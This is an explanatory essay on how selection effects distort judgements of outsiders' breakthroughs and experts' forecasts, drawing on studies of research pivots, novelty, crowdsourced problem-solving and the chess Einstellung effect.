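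The list doesn't show how many people tried. Outsiders made 67% of the breakthroughs in this example, but they were 95% of the people trying. Without them, the world would have missed 10 of the 15 breakthroughs. But a funder with 100 grants and no other information should give them to insiders, who would produce one breakthrough on average, compared with 0.1 from 100 outsiders.

The same arithmetic applies to people who judge ideas. If 10,000 people toss coins to decide whether each of ten new ideas is good, about ten people will be right every time. Anyone who later looks for people who judged every idea correctly will find some, even though they were only guessing.

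### Failures that leave no record

In 2003 the management researcher Jerker Denrell described a wider version of this problem, which he called the undersampling of failure. Companies with bad strategies close or change their strategies, so people who study existing companies mostly see the strategies that worked. According to Krakovsky (2004), Denrell got the idea at a seminar where the speaker said that people who had founded several companies were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly would take the same qualities, because a persistent and persuasive person can put far more money into a bad project. Pauling was as persistent about vitamin C as Wegener was about continental drift.

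Denrell also pointed out that risky strategies look better than they are when only the successes are visible. Suppose outsiders and insiders produce equal numbers of ideas with the same average value, but the standard deviation is twice as large for outsiders' ideas. If the values in each group follow a bell curve, about 98% of the ideas at least three insider standard deviations above average will come from outsiders. So will about 98% of the ideas at least that far below average, but few people write books about these failures. The wider spread is an advantage to an investor who can drop a bad idea cheaply, but a disadvantage to a hospital choosing a treatment.

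### Which stories people retell

People retell surprising successes more than ordinary ones. On the Freakonomics podcast, the economist Steven Levitt explains that people remember wild predictions that came true, partly because whoever made them keeps reminding everyone. Nobody gains much from listing the predictions that failed. American football fans still talk about Joe Namath's promise that the New York Jets would win the Super Bowl, which they did. Levitt and his co-host think most losing teams probably also had a player who promised a win.

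Even the standard illustration of this kind of error has been embellished. In the story, the wartime statistician Abraham Wald looks at a diagram of bullet holes in returning bombers and advises putting armour where there are no holes, since planes hit there never came back. Wald did write about aircraft damage, but his report was all mathematics. It had no pictures or story about armour, according to One Useful Thing's *When Survivorship Bias meets Superstitious Learning*, and the famous diagram dates from 2016.

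If writers retell an outsider's breakthrough four times as often as an insider's, there would be 40 stories about the 10 outsiders in the first example for every 5 about insiders. Outsiders would then be the subject of 89% of the stories.

Writers can raise that share further by relabelling insiders as outsiders. Most successful people have some feature that makes them look like an outsider, such as youth, an odd job or a first degree in another subject. If a writer relabels two of the five successful insiders on such grounds, outsiders' share of the stories rises to 94%. It is a mistake to count Einstein as an outsider because he was a patent clerk but leave out the other patent clerks with physics degrees. A loose definition does no harm if it also applies to the people who failed. Suppose that 200 of the 500 insiders, including those two, were young or had odd jobs. Counting all 200 as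 outsiders gives the outsiders 12 breakthroughs from 10,200 people, a rate of about 0.12%, while the remaining insiders still succeed 1% of the time.

An experiment shows how easily the same successes can support opposite stories. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) chose five companies, including Facebook and Spotify, each with one founder who had finished college and one who had dropped out. They showed some participants the graduates and others the dropouts. Everyone then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to build a billion-dollar company, with a $1 bonus for picking a winner.

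Of those who had seen the graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen the dropouts and 47% of those who had seen no examples. The analysis included only people who had correctly answered questions about what they had seen, so the 857 who saw examples knew the list was one-sided. Most were at least fairly confident in their bets. They were online workers who may never have thought about the question, and a grant panel might be harder to sway. But a bestseller about dropouts might sway people more, because its stories are vivid and its readers usually aren't asked how the examples were chosen.

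### Bold predictions that come true

Someone who predicts a boom every year for 20 years and is right once can truthfully claim to have called the boom. Levitt's mother, a self-proclaimed psychic, predicted a stock market crash every year and was right twice in 15 years. The Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, is a fairer measure, and lower is better. Suppose a boom comes once in 20 years and two people have no idea which year it will be. The one who is certain of a boom every year scores 0.95, while the one who gives it a 5% chance every year scores about 0.05 but can't claim to have called it.

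Denrell and Fang (2010) argued in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme outcome can be a sign of poor judgement. They supported the argument with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and data on professional economists. They reasoned that extreme outcomes are rare, so a forecaster who uses all the available information seldom predicts one. Christina Fang says in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to predict extreme outcomes.

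A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Outcomes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and an outcome above 2 counts as a boom. Two forecasters see the same clue, which equals the outcome plus a random error that varies just as much. Half of the variation in the clue is therefore noise, so the best forecast is half the clue. The careful forecaster predicts that, while the bold one predicts the full value of the clue. About 228 of 10,000 rounds will be booms.

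| | Careful forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Boom predictions | 23 | 786 |
| Booms correctly predicted | 14 | 145 |
| Share of boom predictions that come true | 61% | 18% |
| Mean squared error over all rounds | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The bold forecaster correctly predicts ten times as many booms but has twice the overall error. Someone looking for the person who foresaw a particular boom would probably find the bold forecaster.

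Denrell and Fang took their real data from seven consecutive *Wall Street Journal* surveys, from 2002 to 2005. Every six months, the newspaper asked about 50 economists to predict figures such as inflation and interest rates. Denrell and Fang counted a forecast as a correct extreme call if the forecast and the outcome were both more than 20% above the average prediction or both more than 20% below it. Economists who made more of these calls were less accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.53 between the share of such calls and average error. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that the economist with the most correct extreme calls, six, was the least accurate of all. His forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, against 17.4% for the others.

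A hostile review on the blog Daily Speculations objects that three years of data are too few, and that people who often make extreme forecasts will naturally have large errors. The first objection is fair, especially because the results come from one period of economic history. The second is close to what Denrell and Fang were saying, but it suggests a milder reading, in which a correct extreme forecast is a sign of boldness rather than stupidity. In the simplified example, the two forecasters have the same information, and anyone who knows the bold one's habit can halve that person's numbers to get the careful forecasts.

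Another objection is that average error is the wrong test when one success makes up for many failures. The bold forecaster in the example finds 131 more booms than the careful one but raises 632 more false alarms, or about five for each extra boom. An investor who gains more than five times as much from a boom as a false alarm costs should prefer the bold forecaster's list. But the same investor could pick out the same cases by following the careful forecaster and acting on any forecast above 1. The investor needs a lower threshold for acting, and exaggerated forecasts are a poor way to get one.

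All the forecasters in the *Journal* survey were professional economists, so the data compare bold insiders with cautious ones and don't directly measure how outsiders perform. Inflation also stays close to what most economists expect in most years, which favors cautious forecasters. The warning about reputations based on one or two hits still applies to new ideas. Denrell thinks even two successful bold predictions are more likely to reflect luck than skill. He also defends the people who doubted that Elvis or the Beatles would succeed, arguing that the evidence at the time probably supported their doubts.

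Checking forecasts only after something dramatic has happened makes the distortion worse. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who made the best possible predictions with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of those predictions. The extremist's average error was 2.51, about four times the ideal forecaster's 0.64. But on the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was smaller, at 1.16 against 1.35. Forecasters who know that people will check forecasts only after disasters therefore have a reason to exaggerate, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out.

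Famous cases can also be unfair to experts. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court cleared them three years later. The public paid no such attention to the times when seismologists gave no warning and no earthquake came.

### Wrong rejections that nobody discovers

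Other selection effects make experts look better than they are. When a panel rejects a good idea and its author gives up, nobody finds out that the panel was wrong. The strict judge in the earlier example missed 6 of the 10 good ideas. If someone later shows that just one of those six was good, people will know of four correct acceptances and one famous mistake. The judge will seem to have recognised 80% of the good ideas, when the true figure is 40%.

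Endorsement also helps an idea succeed. Suppose that a panel has 200 equally promising ideas and picks 100 of them by drawing lots. If the money and staff given to the chosen ideas raise their chance of success from 10% to 30%, about 30 of them will succeed, compared with about 10 of the rejected ones. The panel will appear to have judged well, even though it chose at random. The advantage can then grow, much as Denrell says that a company that had a great year through luck starts the next year ahead.

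These two effects make whoever controls the money look wiser than they are. In most sciences experts control it, but outsiders would look just as wise if they controlled it instead.

The philosopher Gradowski (2024) argues in *Fringe Theories* that science suffers from intolerance of fringe ideas. She points out that scientists ridiculed many theories that later became mainstream, and that this delayed important research. Such cases prove that scientists sometimes wrongly dismiss good ideas, but not how often. Looking only at theories that were eventually accepted makes fringe ideas seem more promising than they are, because it leaves out the failures. It also makes wrong dismissals seem rarer than they are, because it leaves out good ideas that never recovered. The accepted theories alone don't show which error is larger.

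The study of what quantum theory means is one idea that did recover. For long periods physicists thought the subject hardly respectable, and journals dismissed the work of David Bohm, one of its leading figures. It has since become fashionable, with large research groups at several British universities, as Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo (2016) describe in *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy*. Some of the people who kept studying it belonged to the Fundamental Fysiks Group, which formed in Berkeley in 1975. One member, John Clauser, later shared a Nobel Prize for experiments on the subject. The group was also keen on telepathy, which has not gained similar acceptance, so a funder who backed the whole group would have supported both.

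### What the rejected claims look like

The best-known survey of rejected claims is Martin Gardner's *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science*, first published under another title in 1952. Gardner, a science writer, covered flat-Earth and hollow-Earth theories, dowsing, flying saucers, quack medicine and Velikovsky's wandering planets. He thought the two main things cranks had in common were that they worked almost entirely apart from other scientists and that they tended towards paranoia. In his account, a typical crank thought himself a genius and his critics stupid or dishonest, believed they were persecuting him, preferred to attack the most famous scientists, and wrote in a jargon of his own.

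Gardner accepted that scientists had sometimes rejected good ideas, but he thought journals in his day were if anything too lenient. His book can't settle the matter, because he chose claims he already considered worthless. A book about misunderstood geniuses has the opposite bias. His description of cranks also fits some people who were right. Semmelweis, for example, ended up calling obstetricians who ignored him murderers.

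Collins and colleagues give a better idea of who the outsiders are, at least in physics. In 2014 a database of dissident scientists listed 2,290 people. Their average age was 65, compared with the early forties for academic physicists in Britain. Relativity was the most popular interest, with 249 people, followed by "new energy" with 211, and 65 people were still interested in cold fusion. Engineers were common, making up at least 11 of the 31 speakers at one conference. Many of the physicists Collins and colleagues discuss had good qualifications, and some had university posts or earlier papers in mainstream journals. So a fair number of these outsiders were specialists from a neighbouring field or former insiders, rather than amateurs. The database doesn't record how many of their ideas were good.

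Physicists mostly filter such work by its author and appearance. The preprint server arXiv, where most physics papers first appear, has required newcomers to get endorsements from established users since 2004. Its moderators also move about 30 physics papers a month into a low-status "general physics" section, while about 3,500 appear in the specialist sections. When Collins asked gravitational-wave researchers why they had ignored a published paper attacking their work, they said they had never heard of the journal or author and that the style was wrong. These shortcuts are sensible for busy people when nearly all such papers are bad. But they would also exclude a correct paper by an unknown author with an odd style, and nobody would notice.

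In 2009 the independent physicist Philip Gibbs set up viXra, a server that rivals arXiv and accepts anything. He told Physics World that it was partly an experiment to find out what was failing to get into arXiv. The first study of the collection, by Kelk and Devine (2012), compared how papers on the two servers are written, so it doesn't show how many of the viXra papers are right.

The record is clearer in mathematics. In 1908 the will of Paul Wolfskehl, a German industrialist, established a prize of 100,000 marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers that had gone unproved since the seventeenth century. The prize committee received 621 attempts in the first year and thousands more after that. Andrew Wiles, a Princeton professor who specialised in number theory, won the prize in 1997. Even this record undercounts failed attempts by professionals, who were less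 likely than amateurs to send theirs to the committee.

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual-motion machines or solutions to three ancient geometry problems, including squaring the circle. Mathematicians later proved that all three problems are impossible under the traditional rules, and perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy, so the policy excluded no valid claims. The US patent office has a more open-minded rule. It rarely asks inventors for a working model, but it can demand one for a perpetual-motion machine. These claims are a poor guide to outsiders' ideas in general, because they were all bound to fail.

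### What a fair track record requires

A fair comparison needs judgements that people wrote down before anyone knew the outcome. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores probabilities that domain experts and superforecasters gave in advance. The comparison also needs a defined pool of ideas, including the dull ones, so that judges can't choose afterwards which of their opinions to mention. Jeppesen and Lakhani's 166 research problems are such a pool.

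Somebody then has to follow up the ideas each judge rejected as well as the ones the judge endorsed. Lerch and colleagues show that the distortion in their simulation disappears if one groups cases by forecast instead of by outcome. For new ideas, that means counting how many of the ideas a judge endorsed turned out well, and how many of the rejected ones did. Editors can trace rejected papers to other journals, and investors can look up the start-ups they turned down. But support itself helps ideas succeed, so a funder that wants to know whether its panel has good judgement would also have to fund a few rejected ideas, picked at random.

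The record also has to be long. By the usual statistical standards, it takes roughly 100 good ideas to distinguish a judge who recognises 60% of them from one who recognises 40%. If 1% of ideas are good, the record must cover about 10,000 ideas. Lifchits and colleagues mention a less laborious way to study rare successes, in which researchers take all the successes and a small random sample of everything else, then correct for the sampling. This works only if someone has kept a list of the ideas that did not succeed.

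## Whether outsiders produce more breakthroughs

Databases of papers and patents come close to allowing a fair comparison because they include uncited work as well as famous successes. Researchers have used them to study whether people who leave their own field are more likely to produce something important. The two largest studies appear to have opposite results.

### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues (2025) analysed 25.8 million papers and 1.72 million patents in *The pivot penalty in research* and found that they tend to have less impact the further their authors have moved from their earlier work. According to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, the data run from 1970 to 2015, and the penalty appeared across fields and career stages and became more noticeable over time.

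Hill and colleagues inferred what a researcher works on from the journals that the researcher cites. They counted how often the author's earlier papers cited each journal, did the same for the new paper, and compared the two lists by their cosine similarity. This is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have no journal in common. Pivot size is one minus the similarity:

pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

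In this formula, a and b are the two lists of counts, a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, and the new paper cites B 3 times and a new journal, C, 4 times. The similarity is (40 × 3) / (50 × 5) = 0.48, so the pivot size is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. For patents, Hill and colleagues used technology classes instead of journals.

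Among papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% reached the top 5% by citations, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. If the size of the pivot made no difference, both figures would be about 5%.

Hill and colleagues found that large pivots were rarer among the top 0.1% of papers than their overall numbers would predict. This suggests that the low average quality of movers' work matters even to a funder looking for rare breakthroughs. It would matter less if the work also varied more in quality, as in Denrell's argument about risky strategies, but large pivots would then be common among the top papers.

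Part of the gap arises because researchers who move differ from those who don't. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's pivots with the same person's other papers, the penalty shrank but did not disappear. The raw figures therefore overstate what a typical researcher would lose by moving. People may also move because their old line of work has stopped producing results, which would make moving look worse than it is. The Covid-19 pandemic helps test this explanation because it drew in researchers whose own subjects were doing well, and the penalty appeared there too.

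A large pivot is only a rough sign of being an outsider. It shows that someone has left their own earlier work, so it identifies newcomers and specialists from other fields. Amateurs with no earlier papers have no pivot to measure, so the study doesn't cover them.

### Surprising papers and long expeditions

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, viewed outsiders much more favourably. They used about 20 million biomedical papers, half a million physics papers and 6.5 million US patents, and measured impact only for work published by 2000, so that citations had time to build up. They first modelled what researchers would probably do next to identify unexpected papers.

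Shi and Evans modeled a paper as a set of contents (its keywords) and contexts (the journals it cites). An ordinary network links points only in pairs. They used a hypergraph, in which one link can join any number of points, so a paper with six keywords is a single link joining six points. This matters because three ideas can be unusual together even when each pair is familiar.

Each keyword gets a list of probabilities, one for each of several hidden dimensions, which turn out to resemble scientific fields. The probabilities add up to 1, and the model chooses them to fit the papers published up to a given year. A set of keywords is more likely to appear in next year's papers if the keywords belong to the same dimension and if each is already popular. The measure of surprise uses only the first of these. In an earlier version of the work, Shi and Evans (2019), in *Science and Technology Advance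 through Surprise*, wrote it as

surprise = −log Σ_d Π_i θ_id

where θ_id is the probability that keyword i belongs to dimension d. To get the score, one multiplies the probabilities of all the paper's keywords within each dimension, adds up the results and takes the negative logarithm. Suppose there are only two dimensions, genetics and optics. Two keywords that each have a 0.9 probability of belonging to genetics give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, for a surprise of about 0.2. If one of them belongs to optics with probability 0.9 instead, the sum falls to 0.18 and the surprise rises to about 1.7.

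The model rated a real combination of contents from the following year as more likely than a random one at least 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, since most random sets of keywords make no sense. But the measure seems to capture something that scientists notice. Shi and Evans compared it with the tags that experts had attached to papers on a recommendation website. Papers with surprising contents tended to have tags such as "New finding", while those with surprising contexts were more often tagged "Controversial" or "Interesting hypothesis".

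Surprising papers were also more likely to be highly cited. Shi and Evans found that nearly half of the biomedical papers that scored highest for surprise in both contents and contexts were among the 10% most cited of their year. A 1997 paper on a program for searching protein and DNA databases was in the 97th percentile for contexts but only the 15th for contents, since it reported no surprising biological discovery. It became one of the 15 most cited papers of all time.

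A lifelong insider can write a surprising paper, so Shi and Evans also looked at where authors had published before. "Career novelty" is high for scientists who have published in an unusual mix of journals, and "team novelty" is high when the members of a team have done so between them. "Expedition novelty" is the average distance between the authors' previous journals and the journal of the new paper. The biomedical papers with the highest expedition novelty were 3.5 times as likely to be hits as a random paper. Expedition novelty predicted hits better than the other two measures did, and the pattern was even stronger in physics. For patents, there was no significant association.

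Shi and Evans conclude that surprising successes arise most often when scientists from one field publish solutions for an audience in a distant one, but their figures support a weaker claim. They sorted papers into 30 equal groups by novelty. If the top group has 3.5 times the usual rate of hits, it produces about 12% of all hits, and the rest come from authors who published closer to their own fields.

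### Why the two studies disagree

Researchers who change fields can produce most of the surprising hits even if their papers are less likely to be hits. Suppose that researchers who stay in their field write 9,000 papers, of which 7% are hits, and researchers who move write 1,000, of which 2% are hits. The stayers then have 630 hits and the movers 20. If 2% of the stayers' hits are surprising, compared with 80% of the movers', the stayers have about 13 surprising hits and the movers 16. Someone who selected papers by outcome, looking only at the surprising hits, would find that most came from movers, although a mover's paper was less than a third as likely as a stayer's to be a hit.

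But it can't explain the 3.5-fold advantage. Shi and Evans calculated that figure over all the published papers in their analysis, including the unremarkable ones, so the figure appears to contradict the pivot penalty.

The different definitions of distance probably explain more. Hill and colleagues compared the journals cited in a researcher's old and new papers, so a large pivot means drawing on unfamiliar literature. Shi and Evans compared the journals in which people publish, so a long expedition means addressing an unfamiliar audience. If a physicist applies her usual methods to a biology problem and publishes in a biology journal, but still cites mostly physics, she has made a small pivot and a long expedition. If she draws on the cell biology literature in a paper for her usual physics journal, she has made a large pivot and hardly any expedition.

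Both results could therefore be right. Researchers may do better when they apply their own tools to another field's problems, as Hopfield did in neuroscience, and worse when they leave those tools behind. This reading fits Hill and colleagues' finding that large pivots draw only weakly on established combinations of earlier knowledge. It is still an inference from the definitions, and sorting the same papers by both measures would test it.

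The expedition measure also has a weakness that may inflate the advantage. The distance between two journals is one minus the sum, over all dimensions, of the products of their probabilities, so it is large whenever either journal covers many fields. A journal spread evenly over ten dimensions is at a distance of 0.9 even from itself. A specialist who publishes in a broad journal such as *Nature* or *Science* would therefore probably count as having travelled far, and papers in those journals collect many citations whoever writes them. Hill and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing papers within the same journal, and still found the penalty.

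Shi and Evans's results on impact also stop in 2000, while Hill and colleagues have another 15 years of data and find a penalty that grew over time. Both studies mostly cover work that got past reviewers. If reviewers are harder on unfamiliar work, the unfamiliar work they accept will be better than what they reject, and outsiders will look better in print than they are on average. Shi and Evans expect the link between surprise and impact to depend on this filter.

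For a funder deciding whether to back someone who is changing fields, the pivot penalty is a better guide than Shi and Evans's result. The penalty holds in comparisons within one journal and within one person's work, whereas Shi and Evans report an association and call for experiments to test whether expeditions have any causal effect. Neither study found an advantage for inventors who change fields.

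### Problems that insiders had failed to solve

InnoCentive, a website that posts companies' research problems, allows a more direct comparison because insiders and outsiders attempt the same problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani based their finding about distance on a survey that asked people who had submitted solutions to rate how far the problem lay from their expertise, from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). The survey produced 320 usable answers, 39 of them from winners. Each additional point on the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, with a standard error of 1.7.

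That is thin evidence for such a widely cited result. When Jeppesen and Lakhani excluded the roughly one in ten respondents who had worked in teams, the effect was slightly smaller. It was also no longer statistically significant, partly because the sample was smaller. The ratings are also subjective. Solvers answered some time after submitting, and prize winners may enjoy remembering the problem as far outside their field.

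Acar and van den Ende (2016), in *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*, studied the same question about distance in a later set of InnoCentive contests. They wrote to 3,005 solvers, and their final sample was 230 whose contests had a declared winner. The number of hours solvers had put in made a significant difference to their chance of winning, but distance on its own did not.

Acar and van den Ende expected the effect of distance to depend on how people search for a solution, so they asked solvers whether they had drawn on one field or many. Among those who worked hard, outsiders did best when they drew on a narrow range of knowledge, and insiders did best when they drew on a wide one. The proposed explanation is that insiders tend to think first of a familiar idea, which gets in the way of others, and looking at other fields helps them move past it. Outsiders already have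 an unfamiliar angle, but connecting it to the problem is hard and takes concentration.

The statistical support is a three-way interaction between distance, effort and breadth of search (odds ratio 0.48, p = 0.008). Interactions like this often fail to reappear in new data, especially when the sample is small and includes few winners. The hypothesis is plausible, but only one result supports it. *The Creative Power of ‘Outsiders’*, from the Association for Psychological Science, quotes Acar and van den Ende concluding from it that insiders can become more creative by spending a lot of time on knowledge from other fields.

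The results also make outsiders look better than they are compared with insiders, because the companies' own scientists had already failed to solve most of the problems, in some cases for years. Suppose a firm's chemists face 100 problems, solve 80 and post the other 20. If outsiders solve 6 of those, about InnoCentive's success rate, a study of the posted problems would count the outsiders' 6 solutions but not the chemists' 80. In this example, outsiders are well worth asking when the chemists are stuck, but would be a poor replacement for them.

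The outsiders were also a self-selected part of their professions. On average, about 240 people read the full statement of a problem and 10 submitted a solution, so most of those who entered had probably seen a way to solve it. Jeppesen and Lakhani mention a chemical engineering problem that had held up a firm for a long time until a physicist solved it with principles of electromagnetism. Physicists who had nothing to offer presumably didn't enter. A grant panel can't rely on the same sorting, because claiming that physics will help takes a researcher much less effort than submitting a solution that works.

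In Jeppesen and Lakhani's survey, 72.5% of winners had based their solution at least partly on one that they or someone else had already developed. Solvers who listed fewer scientific interests were, if anything, more likely to win. So the typical successful outsider on InnoCentive seems to be a specialist applying a known method in a new field. These findings give little support to the idea that ignorance is an advantage in itself.

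### Students who change subject, and fields that lose a star

If the penalty for established researchers comes from leaving behind expertise, contacts and a reputation, people who change fields before they have any of these should avoid most of it. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examines 171,347 applications for doctoral programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. The paper measures the distance between two subjects by comparing the words researchers in each use in their abstracts. A move from physics to astronomy is about an average pivot on this scale, and one from psychology to neuroscience is about twice as far.

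The average pivot was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission (0.8 percentage points against a baseline of 15%), after allowing for grades, test scores, the standing of the applicant's previous university and other differences. The effect is small, about the same as having a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. A recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of it, though this result was statistically clear on only two of the three measures of distance that Xiang and colleagues tried.

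Once enrolled, the average pivoter had a 10.7% lower graduation hazard, the rate at which students who have not yet graduated do so. Pivoters published about as much as other students, received about as many citations, and were no more likely, on the main measure, to be in the top fifth of their cohort for publications or citations. These results show no sign of a high-risk, high-reward pattern from changing subject early, and no publication penalty either. However, being in the top fifth of a cohort of doctoral students falls far short of a breakthrough, and many of these students have barely started their careers.

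Pivoters who were admitted from other subjects took longer to graduate than other students and published no more. If committees were too wary of such applicants, as the admission gap might suggest, the ones who got in would have met a higher standard than everyone else, and one would expect them to do better afterwards. Their results therefore count against the idea that committees were turning away a lot of hidden talent. The test is rough because it comes from a single university and compares averages, when the most informative students would be those whom a committee nearly rejected. Xiang and colleagues also warn that they can't show that changing subject caused the slower progress.

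Better evidence that insiders keep good outsiders away comes from the deaths of eminent scientists. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens to a field in the life sciences when a leading scientist dies early. The timing of such a death has little to do with the state of the field, so the comparison is closer to an experiment than the citation studies are. After the death, the scientist's collaborators publish much less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist publish more.

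A working-paper version of the study by Azoulay and colleagues covered 452 deceased scientists and found that outsiders' articles in a star's field rose by 8.6% on average after the star's death. The new articles drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues also report that these articles were more likely to come from people who had not been active in the field before. Outsiders seemed reluctant to challenge the field's leadership while the star was alive. Even after the death, they moved only into fields where the remaining insiders were less hostile to outside ideas.

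"Outsider" in this study means someone who had not collaborated with the star. Most were presumably life scientists from a neighbouring area, so the finding is about adjacent specialists and is weak evidence about physicists or amateurs. It is also consistent with the pivot penalty, because these people chose which field to enter and when, and 8.6% is a modest rise. But it shows that some good work by outsiders was missing from the record until a star died. If the people with the best ideas for a field stay out because its leaders are unwelcoming, the average performance of those who do move will understate what outsiders could achieve.

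### Whether citations undervalue outsiders

Established researchers might also ignore outsiders' work after it appears. Citations would then measure how welcome the author is as well as how good the idea is, and part of the pivot penalty would reflect a lack of recognition. *Adapting to LLMs* (2025) interprets the lower impact of large moves as a sign that outsiders bring fresh perspectives but have trouble getting recognition for them. *Researchers who 'pivot' into new fields* (2025), a Nature editorial on Hill and colleagues' study, argues that researchers should not suffer a citation penalty for moving.

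Shi and Evans found that papers that won Nobel prizes combined contents in surprising ways but scored below average for surprising contexts. They suggest that disciplinary communities, which give the awards, undervalue work that crosses their borders. They also found that scientists are far more likely to cite journals similar to the one they are publishing in than distant ones, which leaves newcomers with fewer likely readers.

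Hill and colleagues tried several ways of separating the quality of the work from the author's reputation. They compared papers within the same journal, which removes differences in where newcomers manage to publish. They also counted how often patents cite a paper, which replaces academic readers with inventors, who have less reason to care whether an author belongs to the right circle. For patents, they used market value, which depends on investors, who care still less. The penalty appeared in all three tests. Shi and Evans's result also weakens the objection, because they too counted citations and found that authors who addressed distant audiences received more of them.

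So reputation may account for some of the penalty, but probably not most of it. The checks do less to address the objection that good ideas from outsiders take longer to catch on. Wegener's theory of continental drift, for example, would have scored badly on almost any measure taken in 1930.

An evaluation published by The Unjournal (2025), which commissions public reviews of research, questions the use of journals instead of fields and says that Hill and colleagues paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. It also raises a related worry about the timing of rewards. Pivot size is measured for each paper, but a researcher who moves to a new field usually stays for more than one. If a researcher wrote one weak paper while learning a new field and then three strong ones, the first would count as evidence of a pivot penalty, but by the last the researcher would appear to have done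 well by staying in the same field.

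## How expertise helps and hinders judgement of new ideas

Someone judging a new idea has to understand it, look for mistakes and guess how much it will matter. Training in the field makes the first two much easier. It helps less with guessing the idea's importance, and sometimes it leads experts to miss a good idea because it looks unfamiliar.

### What experts recognise

Strong chess players recognise good moves more than they calculate them. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces on sight. Learning that many takes about ten years of serious play. Simon later defined intuition as this kind of recognition, in which something in the situation brings back a memory that supplies the answer. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both accept this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although Kahneman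 spent much of his career showing how intuition fails and Klein spent much of his studying how well it serves firefighters.

Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how they knew. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a set of signs, some of them not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a doctor who had treated only adults might have drawn the opposite conclusion from them.

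Experts also need these patterns to notice that something is new. Bavato's *With New Eyes* (2020) gives the example of Paulus Potter's enormous 1647 painting of a bull, which most visitors to its museum in The Hague now barely glance at. A cattle expert would notice that the animal never existed, because Potter combined sketches of six animals of very different ages. But experts can also mistake something new for something familiar. Bavato mentions patent examiners who rejected inventions as obvious even though the combination of elements was demonstrably new.

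An expert's advantage depends on familiar material. According to Reingold and Sheridan, chess masters remember positions from real games far better than weaker players do, but the difference almost vanishes when the pieces are placed at random. By analogy, experts would judge an idea with no familiar parts little better than novices would. Few ideas, even unconventional ones, are that unfamiliar. Wegener's theory of continental drift was strange, but it rested on fossils and rocks that geologists knew well.

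The patterns that expert reviewers remember are mostly precedents and typical faults. Physicists saw at once that cold fusion should have produced a deadly number of neutrons, while many of the chemists who applauded it did not. But recalling an answer quickly can stop a reviewer from looking for a better one.

### How a familiar solution hides a better one

Practising one method can keep people from noticing another, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. He gave people five problems that the same long method would solve, followed by two that also had a much shorter solution. More than 80% stuck with the long method. He then gave them a problem that only the short method could solve, and 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not practised the long method first.

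Luchins's participants were hardly experts, as they had only a few minutes' practice. Later studies often tested experts outside their own field, for example by changing the rules of bridge and watching bridge players struggle. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, instead tested chess players on ordinary chess. They showed 34 strong players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was the "smothered mate", a famous five-move trick that all young players learn, and the other was a less familiar mate in three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw the same position with one bishop moved, so that only the shorter mate worked. Weaker players saw only this altered position.

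| Players | Strength (standard deviations above the average rated player) | Found the short mate with the famous one available | Found it with the famous one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Masters | 5.5 | 100% | Not needed |
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | Not in the main test | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | Not in the main test | 13% |
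| Class C | 0 | Not in the main test | 0% |

Seeing the famous trick lowered the chess experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill. Masters who could see it did about as well as Class B players who could not, and a Class B player has almost no chance of beating a Master.

Every player looked for something shorter after spotting the smothered mate, and those who failed spent about as long looking as those who succeeded, typically seven to ten seconds, so laziness doesn't explain the result. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tracked the eyes of another group of Candidate Masters. The players said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate. The smothered mate slowed players down even after it was removed from the position. Those who had seen it first took 78 seconds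 to find the short mate in the altered position, against 37 seconds for similar players who started with that position.

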